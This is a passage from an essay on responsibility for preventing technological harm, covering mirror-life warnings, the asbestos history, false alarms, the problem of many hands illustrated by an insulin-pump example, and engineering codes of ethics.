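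Perrin's point about immunity directly challenges the first step of the argument, and more experiments could help settle it. His point about antibiotics is weaker, because doctors can treat patients but nobody can give antibiotics to every wild plant and animal.

In September 2025 the US National Academies held a workshop on the dispute, at the request of a fund that some of the warning's authors advise. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record varied views and no consensus. One speaker said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing, while others asked for a research agenda and clear milestones at which scientists would stop and reconsider. Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, so a mirror version might help someone build a cell that copies itself.

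The critics' doubts do not justify building mirror bacteria. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror organisms, so very little is lost by not building the organisms. Even a small probability of a worldwide catastrophe is therefore enough to justify restraint. The doubts matter more for mirror ribosomes, which could make some drugs easier to produce. A ban would sacrifice that benefit, and biologists disagree about how much closer mirror ribosomes would bring anyone to making a living mirror cell.

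Researchers can reduce this uncertainty without making anything dangerous. BBC Science Focus reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection would help people monitor the danger, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that any countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria once they had spread.

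### A century of warnings about asbestos

Berg's committee warned about a harm that nobody had seen. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, had stronger evidence when she reported in 1898 that dust from asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, was injuring workers. A microscope showed sharp, jagged particles in the dust. The European Environment Agency describes the case in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001).

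At about the same time, a London doctor named Montague Murray treated a man who had spent 14 years in an asbestos factory. The man said that all ten others who had worked in his room were dead. He died too, and Murray found asbestos in his lungs. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but said he had heard that factories were now doing more to control dust. Officials could have tested the man's account cheaply by tracing former workers, but they left asbestos off the list of occupational diseases that qualified for compensation.

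In 1930 a British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of the workers it examined. Regulations followed in 1931, but they covered dust in asbestos factories and did little to protect the builders and insulation workers who used the products. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at one factory had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, even in people who had only lived near the mines. Britain banned the last common type of asbestos in 1999, and the European Union agreed that year to do the same by 2005.

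The agency's report estimates that asbestos will cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in western Europe over about 35 years. It also cites a Dutch study of the effects of delay in the Netherlands, where asbestos was expected to claim about 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. The country banned asbestos in 1993. A ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 of those victims and saved some 19 billion euros in building and compensation costs.

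The warnings had so little effect partly because asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear. Inspectors who visited factories saw only the people who were still well enough to work. Asbestos was also cheap and useful, and manufacturers profited from it while workers bore most of the harm.

Scientists heeded Berg's warning, while manufacturers and governments did little about Deane's, even though her evidence was stronger because she had seen sick workers and he had only a hypothesis. Berg and his colleagues could stop their own experiments, but Deane could only report to people who would have had to restrict somebody else's profitable business.

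### How common are false alarms?

People who act on early warnings will sometimes act on mistaken ones. In early 1976, a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. The strain resembled the virus that scientists then associated with the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions. Government health experts could not say how likely an epidemic was, but they knew a vaccine would take months to produce. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided about $135 million for it.

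More than 40 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine in 1976, but the expected epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme in December, after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated roughly one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The vaccine's developers could have foreseen that mass vaccination would injure a few people, though not necessarily in this way. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, came to favour storing the new vaccine until the virus spread. Stockpiling would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm, although a fast epidemic might have spread before enough people could be vaccinated.

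In the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that people had described as false alarms and accepted only four as such. These were the swine flu programme, American restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on treating food with radiation, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In the other cases, they concluded that the risk was real or still undecided, that no regulator had acted on the alarm, or that the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

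The four false alarms among the 88 cases (about 5%) don't show how often warnings in general are false, because the cases came from lists of alleged mistakes rather than from a sample of all warnings. The count also leaves out undecided cases. Some of these may be false alarms that nobody has been able to disprove, because it is much harder to show that a substance is harmless than to show that it is harmful. Hansen and Tickner also count only alarms that led to regulation, which excludes those that did damage in other ways, for example by frightening people away from a safe product.

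They show that critics of precaution often call something a false alarm without good evidence. But a regulator cannot use the count to estimate how likely the next warning is to be true.

### Can anyone prove that prevention worked?

The absence of an epidemic of engineered bacteria in 1976 could mean that containment prevented one or that the bacteria were never dangerous. Similarly, if nobody builds a mirror bacterium, nobody will learn for certain whether one would have been as destructive as Adamala and colleagues fear.

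One indirect way to judge how serious a danger is is to relax a precaution gradually and watch what happens. Researchers gained experience under the NIH rules and no serious harm appeared. This was evidence that the original danger had been small, but it did not show that every experiment on the 1974 list had been safe. The method is unsuitable for a mirror bacterium, because a single failure could be irreversible.

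We can also judge whether acting on a warning prevented harm by comparing places that acted differently. Around 1960, the American drug regulator Frances Kelsey delayed approval of thalidomide, a sedative, because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. In West Germany, where the drug was on sale, thousands of children were born with severe deformities, while the United States had very few such cases. The comparison is convincing because other countries suffered the harm that she prevented. We can't make this kind of comparison for a danger that would affect the whole world at once.

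Hindsight makes early warnings look clearer than they were. We remember Deane because she was right about asbestos, but officials had many other reports about factory conditions to read. To find out how reliable early warnings are, researchers would have to list the warnings from a given period before anyone knew the outcomes, and then follow all of them. The warning about mirror life could be a useful entry, because its predictions about immune responses already conflict with Perrin's.

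Early restraint may be hard for other groups to copy, even where it worked. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told Michigan Public that very few people could do recombinant DNA research in 1975, while the tools are now cheap and widespread. Most American researchers in the field also depended on one funder. Mirror bacteria have no market, so a biologist who gives them up loses a research project but no customers. An asbestos manufacturer that stopped alone would have lost sales to its competitors without protecting many workers, and AI companies considering a pause face a similar difficulty. Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality. That is good advice, but it comes too late for industries that already have products to sell. Companies in those industries need rules that also bind their competitors.

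## Who must act when many people share the work?

Berg and his colleagues could pause their research because they controlled their own experiments. In a large company, hundreds of people may each do a small part of the work, and nobody may be able to notice that the parts add up to something dangerous.

This is the problem of many hands, which Bovens took from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or by blaming everyone. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson 1980) argues that both responses distort responsibility. A minister who "takes responsibility" for a failure she knew nothing about typically suffers little, and the search for those who contributed often stops there. Blaming everyone equally treats an official who ignored a warning as no worse than one who never received it.

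Thompson (2017) prefers to look for individuals whose acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and who did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* argues that this search can go further than people expect. For example, no single person caused all the environmental damage of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but investigators may well find out who skipped the usual drilling precautions. An executive cannot excuse herself by saying she did not foresee which workers would cut corners, because she should have known that people under pressure to finish quickly often neglect safety. Even so, Thompson concedes that all the individual faults together often seem much smaller than the harm.

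According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define the problem more strictly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). They say it occurs when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any of its members responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees think philosophers are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible in such cases. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gaps people find in new AI systems are either problems of many hands or problems about the responsibility of groups as agents.

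The dispute about blame matters less for prevention, because a group can leave a task undone long before anyone is hurt. After analysing climate change, van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011) proposed in *The Problem of Many Hands* that the problem be defined as a gap in how people distribute responsibility, which can exist before any harm occurs. *Moral responsibility in R&D networks* points out that most people in research and development may agree that somebody should deal with a technology's harmful effects. But the laboratory researchers can leave this to the manufacturers at the end of the chain, while the manufacturers assume the researchers have done it.

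### Five small risks

Suppose five teams at a company each design one part of an insulin pump: the sensor, the dosing software, the motor, the battery and the alarm. Each part has a 1% chance of containing a fault that will seriously injure a patient within a year. The faults are independent, so a fault in one part doesn't change the chance of a fault in another. The company accepts any part with a risk below 3%, so all five parts pass.

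The probability that all five parts are free of such faults is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the risk that at least one fault will injure somebody is about 4.9%. If the company also sets a 3% limit for the whole pump, it is about to sell a pump that is too dangerous by its own standard, although no team has broken a rule. If every team had used its full 3%, the combined risk would have been about 14%. To keep the whole pump below 3%, the company would have to limit each team to about 0.6%.

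The motor team cannot do this calculation without the other teams' figures, and nobody is assigned to collect them. If a patient is injured, each team can show that it stayed well within its limit. The manager who set the limits seems more to blame, but perhaps she set them for an older pump with only one risky part and has since retired.

Somebody must therefore have the duty to add up the risks and to look for dangers that appear in none of the five figures. A sensor that responds slightly late and software that doses slightly early may each be harmless, but together they could give a patient too much insulin. The person with this duty also needs the power to delay the pump, or she may end up like Boisjoly, who understood the danger before the Challenger launch but could not stop the launch.

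Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, similarly recommends that organisations name overseers to monitor how the whole organisation works and fix any weaknesses they find, or recommend fixes. If their neglect leads to a disaster, it will be clear whom to blame, however many other people contributed. Thompson admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands, but the overseers would have a precisely defined job.

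The Deepwater Horizon case shows what can happen without such a person. Several government agencies oversaw drilling in the Gulf, and none had overall authority. The main agency also had to promote the industry it regulated. The explosion killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. Thompson thinks the diffuse oversight probably contributed to the disaster. The government later split the main agency into three to separate its conflicting tasks.

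Overseers should be independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because those who know most about drilling usually come from the industry. Thompson proposes adding a council of citizens who are more willing to challenge experts. He is wary of adding a higher level of overseers, because they would need overseers of their own. The pump company could likewise have both a safety manager who knows the product and an outside inspector, as long as everyone knows which of them must work out the total.

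### Who should get which duty?

Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, mentions several ways people can come to owe something: helping to cause a situation, benefiting from it, being associated with the people affected and being able to help. The philosopher David Miller uses a similar list for what he calls remedial responsibility, the responsibility to put a bad situation right. Dzah's thesis on Miller's account explains that Miller wants people to consider all these connections together. Miller was writing about what nations owe to people in poverty, but much of this also applies to a company.

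If duties follow causal contributions, each pump team must reduce the risk from its own part. This is sensible, but it makes no team responsible for the total risk, since every team contributed equally to it.

If capacity decides who must act, the head of engineering should, because she can order the teams to hand over their figures. But capacity can mean how effectively someone would act or how little she would have to sacrifice. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian 2019) explains Miller's objection that these may pick out different people. The strongest swimmer on a beach would be the most effective rescuer of a drowning child, but a weaker swimmer already in the water might save the child with less sacrifice. The person best placed to do one job may also do more good elsewhere, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out.

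A test engineer might know most about the total because she happens to receive all five reports. She should speak up if she notices the problem. But a company that gives safety duties to whoever has read the reports gives people a reason not to read them. Assigning duties by role avoids this, because a safety manager has to read the reports. This only helps if someone has created the right role, and nobody in this company has done so.

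The shareholders benefit from the pump, but few of them could interpret a fault rate. So knowing who benefits is more useful for deciding who should pay for the safety work than for deciding who should do it.

An allocation of duties should pass three tests:

- It is complete if somebody has each task that prevention requires. Brooks quotes Miller's view that, where suffering could be relieved, people are "morally bound to hold somebody" responsible for relieving it. The same seems true of serious harm that someone could still prevent.
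- It is fair if nobody carries a burden out of proportion to her means, her power and her part in the problem. Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands*, say it makes little moral sense to give someone responsibility for a matter and no say in it.
- It is effective if the people chosen are likely to prevent the harm.

These tests can conflict. The most effective choice may be the conscientious engineer who never refuses extra work, but it would be unfair to give her all of it. Doorn (2012) found that judging allocations by their efficacy was the most powerful approach, but that fairness also had to count. She suggested looking for fair procedures. The 2015 book similarly proposes involving people in deciding how to divide responsibilities, in the hope that they will accept the result. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people with different moral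 theories will agree on what is fair. That is a good objection to expecting full agreement, but the pump teams can agree that somebody must do the sum without agreeing on a theory of fairness.

The best arrangement for the pump seems to be a mixed one, in which each team is responsible for its own part, a safety manager with enough knowledge and authority is responsible for the whole, and the company pays for her work out of its profits. Until that role exists, the test engineer should warn someone who can create it. Persson and Hedlund point out that ability is not fixed, so if the best candidate lacks the necessary skills, the company can train her.

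Appointing a safety manager does not relieve the teams of responsibility. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2017) shows that dividing responsibility in this way is hard to avoid. In a large class of situations where no one person dictates the decision, an organisation can guarantee that someone is responsible for every outcome only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of that outcome.

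### Sharing responsibility without blame

Some harms come from the habits of an entire market, where no manager can assign duties. For such cases, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposes a social connection model in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), on which people who take part in social structures with unjust results share responsibility for them. According to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), the anti-sweatshop movement inspired the model. Shoppers do nothing morally wrong by buying clothes, but many felt responsible for the conditions of distant garment workers. Young calls this responsibility political, to distinguish it from moral or legal responsibility, and thinks people meet it by working together to change the structure. How much each person should do depends on things like their power and how much they gain from the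 current arrangement.

Young's model would suit the pump company's case if all manufacturers rushed their testing because hospitals always bought the first pump available. Hospitals, patients, regulators and manufacturers would have to change this together, and looking for a culprit might only delay them. The model is much less suited to adding up five teams' risks, because if everyone at the company shares that task, each can wait for the others. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish funders, warns that in medicine a collective responsibility for putting research into practice may likewise become nobody's.

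Critics think Young excuses too much. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that her model plays down the culpability of the American people, as a political collective, for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum asked why people who neglect such a responsibility for years should not eventually be blameworthy. This is hard for Young to answer, because a shopper who has just learned about sweatshops has done nothing wrong yet, but one who has known for ten years and not acted has to explain why.

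### Does the threat of blame keep people quiet?

A safety manager can only add up the risks people report to her. Suppose the alarm team discovers that its real risk is 4%. If it reports this, the launch will be late and the team may lose its bonus. If a patient is later injured, a lawyer could use the report to prove that the team knew about the risk. This is an example of the trade-off van de Poel and Sand describe between blaming people for defects and learning about the defects.

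They conclude that responsible innovation depends especially on accountability, the virtue of responsibility and a willingness to take responsibility. The alarm team would have to explain what went wrong, but it would have less reason to hide the fault if explaining it did not automatically lead to punishment.

A defender of deterrence could reply that this relies too much on people's good character. Conscientious engineers may report defects anyway, but a careless company may ignore the defects to save money unless it expects to pay for the injuries. The asbestos manufacturers, for example, had many opportunities to take responsibility voluntarily and didn't.

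In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and NASA removes their names. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

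Denmark's experience shows more clearly how legal protection can encourage people to report mistakes. Danish air traffic controllers had feared punishment and press coverage if they reported theirs. In 2001 a new law made their reports confidential and protected them from punishment, except in cases such as sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol. The Global Aviation Information Network, an international safety group, reported in 2004 that Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

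Controllers are very unlikely to have suddenly made 65 times as many mistakes, so most incidents must have gone unreported before. But the law also made reporting compulsory, and the comparison has no control group, so we cannot tell how much of the increase came from the protection. We also cannot tell from the number of reports how many accidents they prevented.

A study of eight hospital units by the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson (1996) supports the idea that people hide mistakes when they are afraid. Units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to discuss them. Eight units is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to reward whichever team reports the fewest faults.

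Deterrence may also be weaker than its defenders assume. In a study of more than 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984, Localio and colleagues (1991) found that fewer than 2% of those injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. A doctor who knew this would have little reason to fear a lawsuit for any particular mistake. This could be an argument for better enforcement or for relying less on lawsuits.

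Van de Poel and Sand seem right about honest mistakes that people report promptly. Deliberate concealment is different, and punishing it makes reporting more attractive. The company can also remain liable for injuries while its employees are protected, so that it has a reason to look for defects and they have less reason to hide them. Employees will still face some pressure, because a company that fears lawsuits may discourage written warnings.

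### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

A supplier is considering a contract to make a cheap pump motor without a safety cut-off. She expects the motor to injure 10 patients. She thinks there is a 90% chance that a competitor will make the same motor if she refuses.

If she is right, refusing has a 10% chance of preventing 10 injuries, or one injury on average. The likelihood of a replacement greatly reduces the good she can do by refusing, but she could do none only if a replacement were certain. Thompson accepts that such excuses are more often true in organisations, where one official can easily replace another. They are less often true when only a few people can build a new technology. A refusal may also persuade others to refuse, as the biologists' warning did in 1974.

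Refusing can even increase the expected harm. If the competitor's motor would injure 15 patients, refusing would lead to 13.5 injuries on average, compared with 10 if the supplier took the contract. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can take a job developing chemical weapons. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Judging by consequences seems to favour accepting, but Williams thought this ignored what it would mean for George to spend his life on work he considered wrong.

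The supplier may have a good reason to accept if she will make a safer motor. But then she has to make it safer, and she should withdraw if she finds she cannot. Many people who use this argument never check whether their version is any better.

The excuse that a competitor would have replaced her does much less to remove the supplier's complicity, meaning her responsibility for taking part in something wrong. Thompson points out that if the excuse works for her, it works for every such competitor, and nobody would be responsible for a motor that someone deliberately built. He therefore counts an act as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it, assuming no other act was sufficient to cause that harm. By this test, the supplier helped to cause the injuries even if ten competitors were waiting to take her place.

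Szigeti (2015), in *Joint Epistemic Action and Collective Moral Responsibility*, thinks people should pay particular attention to acts that could be necessary or sufficient for a harm, but accepts that other contributions can be wrong too. *Taxing Meat*, an article on antibiotic resistance, explains that such a contributor may be failing to do her fair share to prevent a shared harm, even if her own effect is imperceptible.

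People who fail to help sometimes say that acting alone would have been useless. *Being implicated* gives the example of a man trapped under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him and walk on. Saving him would have taken two people, so each can truthfully say that he would still have died if she alone had gone to him. But none of them knew that, and if all three had gone to look, they would have met and lifted the beam.

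The supplier is in a similar position if she cannot keep the motor off the market by herself. Refusing the contract may avoid complicity, but it does little for the patients. If she also wants to protect them, she can warn the regulator or ask her competitors to agree on a minimum standard. On Goodin's account, being responsible means seeing to it that something happens, so if another supplier would probably replace her, she has a reason to look for other ways to prevent the harm.

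### Can a company have a duty of its own?

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks organisations can be responsible in their own right. Braham and van Hees report that he describes a "problem of no hands", in which a group is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. This might happen through voting. Suppose three directors vote separately on three parts of the pump, and the company sells it if each part wins a majority.

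| Director | Is the sensor safe? | Is the software safe? | Is the battery safe? | Should we sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cole | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every part passes by two votes to one, so the company sells a pump that all three directors think it should not sell. On Pettit's view, the judgement that the pump is safe enough belongs to the company. If a company can make judgements and act on them, it can also have a duty to prevent harm. It suits some duties well, such as monitoring a pump for twenty years, because the company will probably outlast the careers of the pump's designers.

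Persson and Hedlund, by contrast, think that only individuals can bear responsibility in a deeper sense, because companies are not conscious and cannot form their own preferences. They still consider it practical to talk about companies' responsibilities, as the law does. Thompson thinks the question of whether organisations are moral agents has few clear practical implications, since either way governments can fine them and individuals will have to respond.

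The voting example shows that a company's decision can differ from what all its directors believe, but not that the directors are blameless. They could have taken a final vote on the whole pump, and whoever designed the procedure should have seen the problem. Persson and Hedlund's position therefore seems more convincing, although prevention rarely depends on which side is right. A company has money, records and authority that its individual employees lack, so it is reasonable to say that it owes patients a safe pump. Unorganised groups, such as the three passers-by, have none of these. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that each member of such a group may be responsible for failing to contribute, but that there is no entity beyond the members to hold responsible.

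A company can only fulfil its duty through particular people. If it has assigned nobody to add up the risks, it is already neglecting its duty to patients, even if the pump never injures anyone.

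## What do codes of conduct and professional obligations add?

Someone at the pump company has to add up the five teams' risks, and one way to make sure this happens is to write the duty down. A code of conduct is a written set of norms for the members of a profession or organisation. Van de Poel and Royakkers sort codes by purpose. Aspirational codes set out values that members should live up to, advisory codes help members work out what those values require in a particular case, and disciplinary codes contain rules with penalties for breaking them.

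Most codes combine aspirations with detailed rules. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, approved by the computing societies ACM and IEEE-CS, has a short version with aspirations and a full version with detailed clauses. Its drafters thought that detailed clauses alone would be legalistic and tedious, and that aspirations alone would sound grand but be empty.

Codes can also serve the people who write them. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues write in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making* that professional associations have historically used codes to establish their status and to convince the public that they deserve to regulate themselves.

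A professional code still applies to an engineer after she changes jobs, unlike her employer's code. The employer can enforce its code more effectively because it can dismiss her, but it can also suspend the code when following it becomes inconvenient. In 1999 the board of the energy company Enron waived its conflict-of-interest rules so that the finance chief could run partnerships that did business with the company. AI companies' safety policies have a similar weakness because the companies can usually rewrite them.

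### Knowing the norm beforehand

Bovens asks people to notice when a norm is at risk of being violated, which is easier when a code already lists the norms. The developers of Google Earth were too absorbed in the technical challenge to think about privacy. Both of the main computing codes include protecting privacy among members' responsibilities, so a team that had worked through either one would at least have had a prompt to consider it.

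A written code also lets other people check what someone does. Bovens requires a responsible person to act on a verifiable code, and a published one is much easier to verify than a private conviction. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, reports that people have used the association's 1992 code to teach students, make decisions and judge whether practitioners behave professionally.

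Whitbeck (2004), in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, thinks the most valuable codes come from problems that engineers have faced. For example, many codes limit the gifts that engineers can accept from business associates, which helps new engineers avoid a problem without having to experience it first. But this reliance on experience makes codes less useful for an emerging technology, because nobody yet has the experience to base the rules on. Whitbeck acknowledges that it has been hard to revise codes fast enough to keep up with technological and social change.

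She also distinguishes rules about acts from responsibilities for ends, much as Goodin does. Almost anyone can follow a rule against taking bribes, but keeping the public safe takes expert knowledge, and the engineer has to work out for herself what to do. A code can require the pump's designers to put patients' safety first, but the designers have to recognize for themselves that a slow sensor and fast software are dangerous together.

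### Three codes compared

The codes of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) all put the public first. They differ much more in what members must do about an unconfirmed danger.

| | NSPE | ACM | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Paramount | The public good is always the primary consideration | Paramount |
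| Looking for dangers | No separate duty, but documents must meet applicable standards | Evaluate systems thoroughly, including their possible risks | No separate duty, but members should improve understanding of technologies' implications |
| Disclosing dangers | If overruled when life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | Report signs of risks that might result in harm | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public or the environment |
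| Heaviest penalty | None in the code itself, but state boards can revoke licences under their own rules | Expulsion | Termination of membership |

The NSPE code, last revised in July 2019, has the most precise duty to warn, but the duty applies only after someone has overruled an engineer's judgement. Boisjoly's side met this condition on the night before the Challenger launch. The chemist who sells a waterproofing spray would not meet it, because nobody has overruled her and she does not know about the wells. The requirement to meet applicable standards doesn't help her much either, since there may be no standard for a substance she was the first to make.

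The IEEE duty begins earlier, because members must disclose anything that "might" endanger the public, but it does not explicitly oblige them to look for such dangers. A member who never asks where the spray goes has nothing to disclose, so she could avoid the duty by staying ignorant unless she also takes seriously the clause that puts public safety first.

The ACM code fits emerging technologies best. Members must thoroughly evaluate computer systems, analyze their possible risks, and disclose limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties. They may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act, but the code warns that careless reporting can itself do harm. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* highlighted a requirement, new in 2018, for "extraordinary" care over the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably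 predict a system's future risks, members should reassess it often during use or not deploy it. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes correctable.

The ACM code is weaker on deliberate harm. It lets members build systems that intentionally harm people if they ensure the harm is ethically justified, which leaves much to whoever makes that judgement. Becker (2018) complained in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* that the ACM had changed its principle on avoiding harm without enough discussion.

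The NSPE code is also relevant to the problem of many hands. It allows one engineer to coordinate a whole project and sign its documents, provided that qualified engineers have signed the parts they prepared. Under this arrangement, one named person at the pump company would have signed for the whole pump. But the code doesn't require the arrangement, so a company can still leave nobody responsible for the whole product.

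### Who can punish a breach?

American states license engineers, and state boards can suspend or revoke those licences. An engineer who loses a licence can no longer sign plans for a bridge. However, many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so plenty of people who design dangerous products have no licence to revoke.

The computing societies can only discipline their members or exclude people from their activities. Under the procedures ACM used in 2022, complainants normally had 180 days to report a violation by another member. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and if a case went to the full council, three-quarters of the council's members had to agree. ACM's leaders could also decline a complaint, for example if the dispute was already in court. At IEEE, a review committee investigates complaints, and according to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*,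 a member can be suspended or lose membership.

Both societies have used these powers. Communications of the ACM reports that the ACM revoked one researcher's membership and banned him from its publications until 2036. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension for a member who had breached the section on treating other people properly, not the clause on public safety.

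A publishing ban can badly damage an academic career, but a developer at a company may never publish anything. She doesn't need to belong to either society to keep her job, so expulsion would do her little harm beyond some embarrassment. The 180-day limit on complaints is also a poor fit for new technologies, because years can pass before anyone discovers the harm a careless design has done. The ACM's leaders could accept a late complaint, but they didn't have to.

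Secrecy also makes codes of conduct less useful for prevention. The ACM keeps its ethics proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, and Communications of the ACM mentions critics who want it to disclose more of its findings. Publishing the findings without names would protect the people involved and let other developers learn from their mistakes, as pilots learn from anonymous safety reports.

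### An agreement among professionals

Even with penalties this weak, professionals have reason to care about a code, the philosopher Michael Davis argues in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991). He regards a code as an agreement among professionals about how to serve a shared ideal. It protects each of them from pressure to cut corners, because each can expect most of the others to resist the same pressure. Without an agreement, an engineer who objects to a dangerous design can appeal only to her own conscience, and her employer can look for a less scrupulous engineer.

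Robert Lund, Morton Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, at first opposed the Challenger launch. The general manager told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund then voted to launch. Davis argues that Lund should have gone on thinking as an engineer, because other people relied on him to do so and engineers had agreed to put safety first. Davis also argues that engineers benefit when their colleagues follow the code, so it is unfair to accept that benefit and then break the code.

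A shared code partly solves the problem of the supplier who expects a competitor to make her dangerous motor if she refuses. If the motor would cause ten injuries and the code lowers the chance that someone replaces her from 90% to 30%, her refusal prevents seven injuries on average instead of one.

But the agreement has to be very widespread to have this effect. Suppose five competitors could make the motor, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping to the code. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With twenty competitors, it falls to about 12%. With five who are each only 50% likely to refuse, it is about 3%. In practice, one refusal may encourage others, as it did among the biologists in 1974, but Davis's defence is strongest where only a few people have the necessary skill.

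In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980), the philosopher John Ladd attacked the idea of a code of professional ethics. He argued that ethics consists of open-ended, critical reflection, so nobody can settle an ethical question by taking a vote or issuing a rule, and someone who obeys a code only because a committee imposed it is not thinking ethically. Once an association adds penalties, he argued, its code becomes something like law. Ladd also thought that professionals have the same basic duties as everyone else, so they need no special ethics.

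Davis can agree that a vote cannot make a wrong act right. But people can create new obligations by agreement, as they do when they make promises. For example, driving on the left is usually wrong once a country has chosen the right-hand side of the road, though it was not wrong before. Ladd could still insist on calling such rules conventions rather than ethics, but that dispute seems to be mostly about words, because engineers would have good moral reasons to follow the rules either way.

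Ladd's practical objections are more worrying. He feared that codes make professionals complacent, since having a code can seem like proof of good conduct. He also thought that codes direct attention to how individual professionals behave and away from what the profession does to society. The first Asilomar conference was open to the same criticism. The ACM's rule that some systems should not be deployed does a little to address Ladd's second objection, but most clauses in all three codes concern individual conduct.

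An agreement among professionals can also work against the public. The NSPE's code used to forbid engineers to compete for contracts on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against it under antitrust law, and the NSPE had to withdraw the ban. The society may well have been partly sincere, but the ban protected engineers' incomes as well as public safety, and outsiders could not easily tell which mattered more to the engineers. Davis's theory can explain why engineers should keep a good agreement, but someone outside the profession still has to check that the agreement is good.

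### Do codes change what people decide?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. They asked participants to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other half were told that it was based on the ACM code, and they saw a short version and could open the full text.

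Everyone then read 11 vignettes adapted from dilemmas that developers had posted online and from an earlier study of business students. In one, the participant could download data to a personal hard drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals responded to any vignette. The result was the same when the researchers counted only those students in the code group who had opened the full text or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

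One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. In the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) would have built such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%). With so few people, chance could easily produce a gap of this size. A rough 95% confidence interval for the code's effect on that share runs from a drop of 13 percentage points to a rise of 24. The experiment is good evidence against a large improvement on this vignette, but it could have missed a small one.

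McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might show an effect. Their study measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a manager waiting for an answer. The choice between two actions was also artificial. Whitbeck compares moral problems to design problems, which usually have several acceptable solutions that someone first has to invent.

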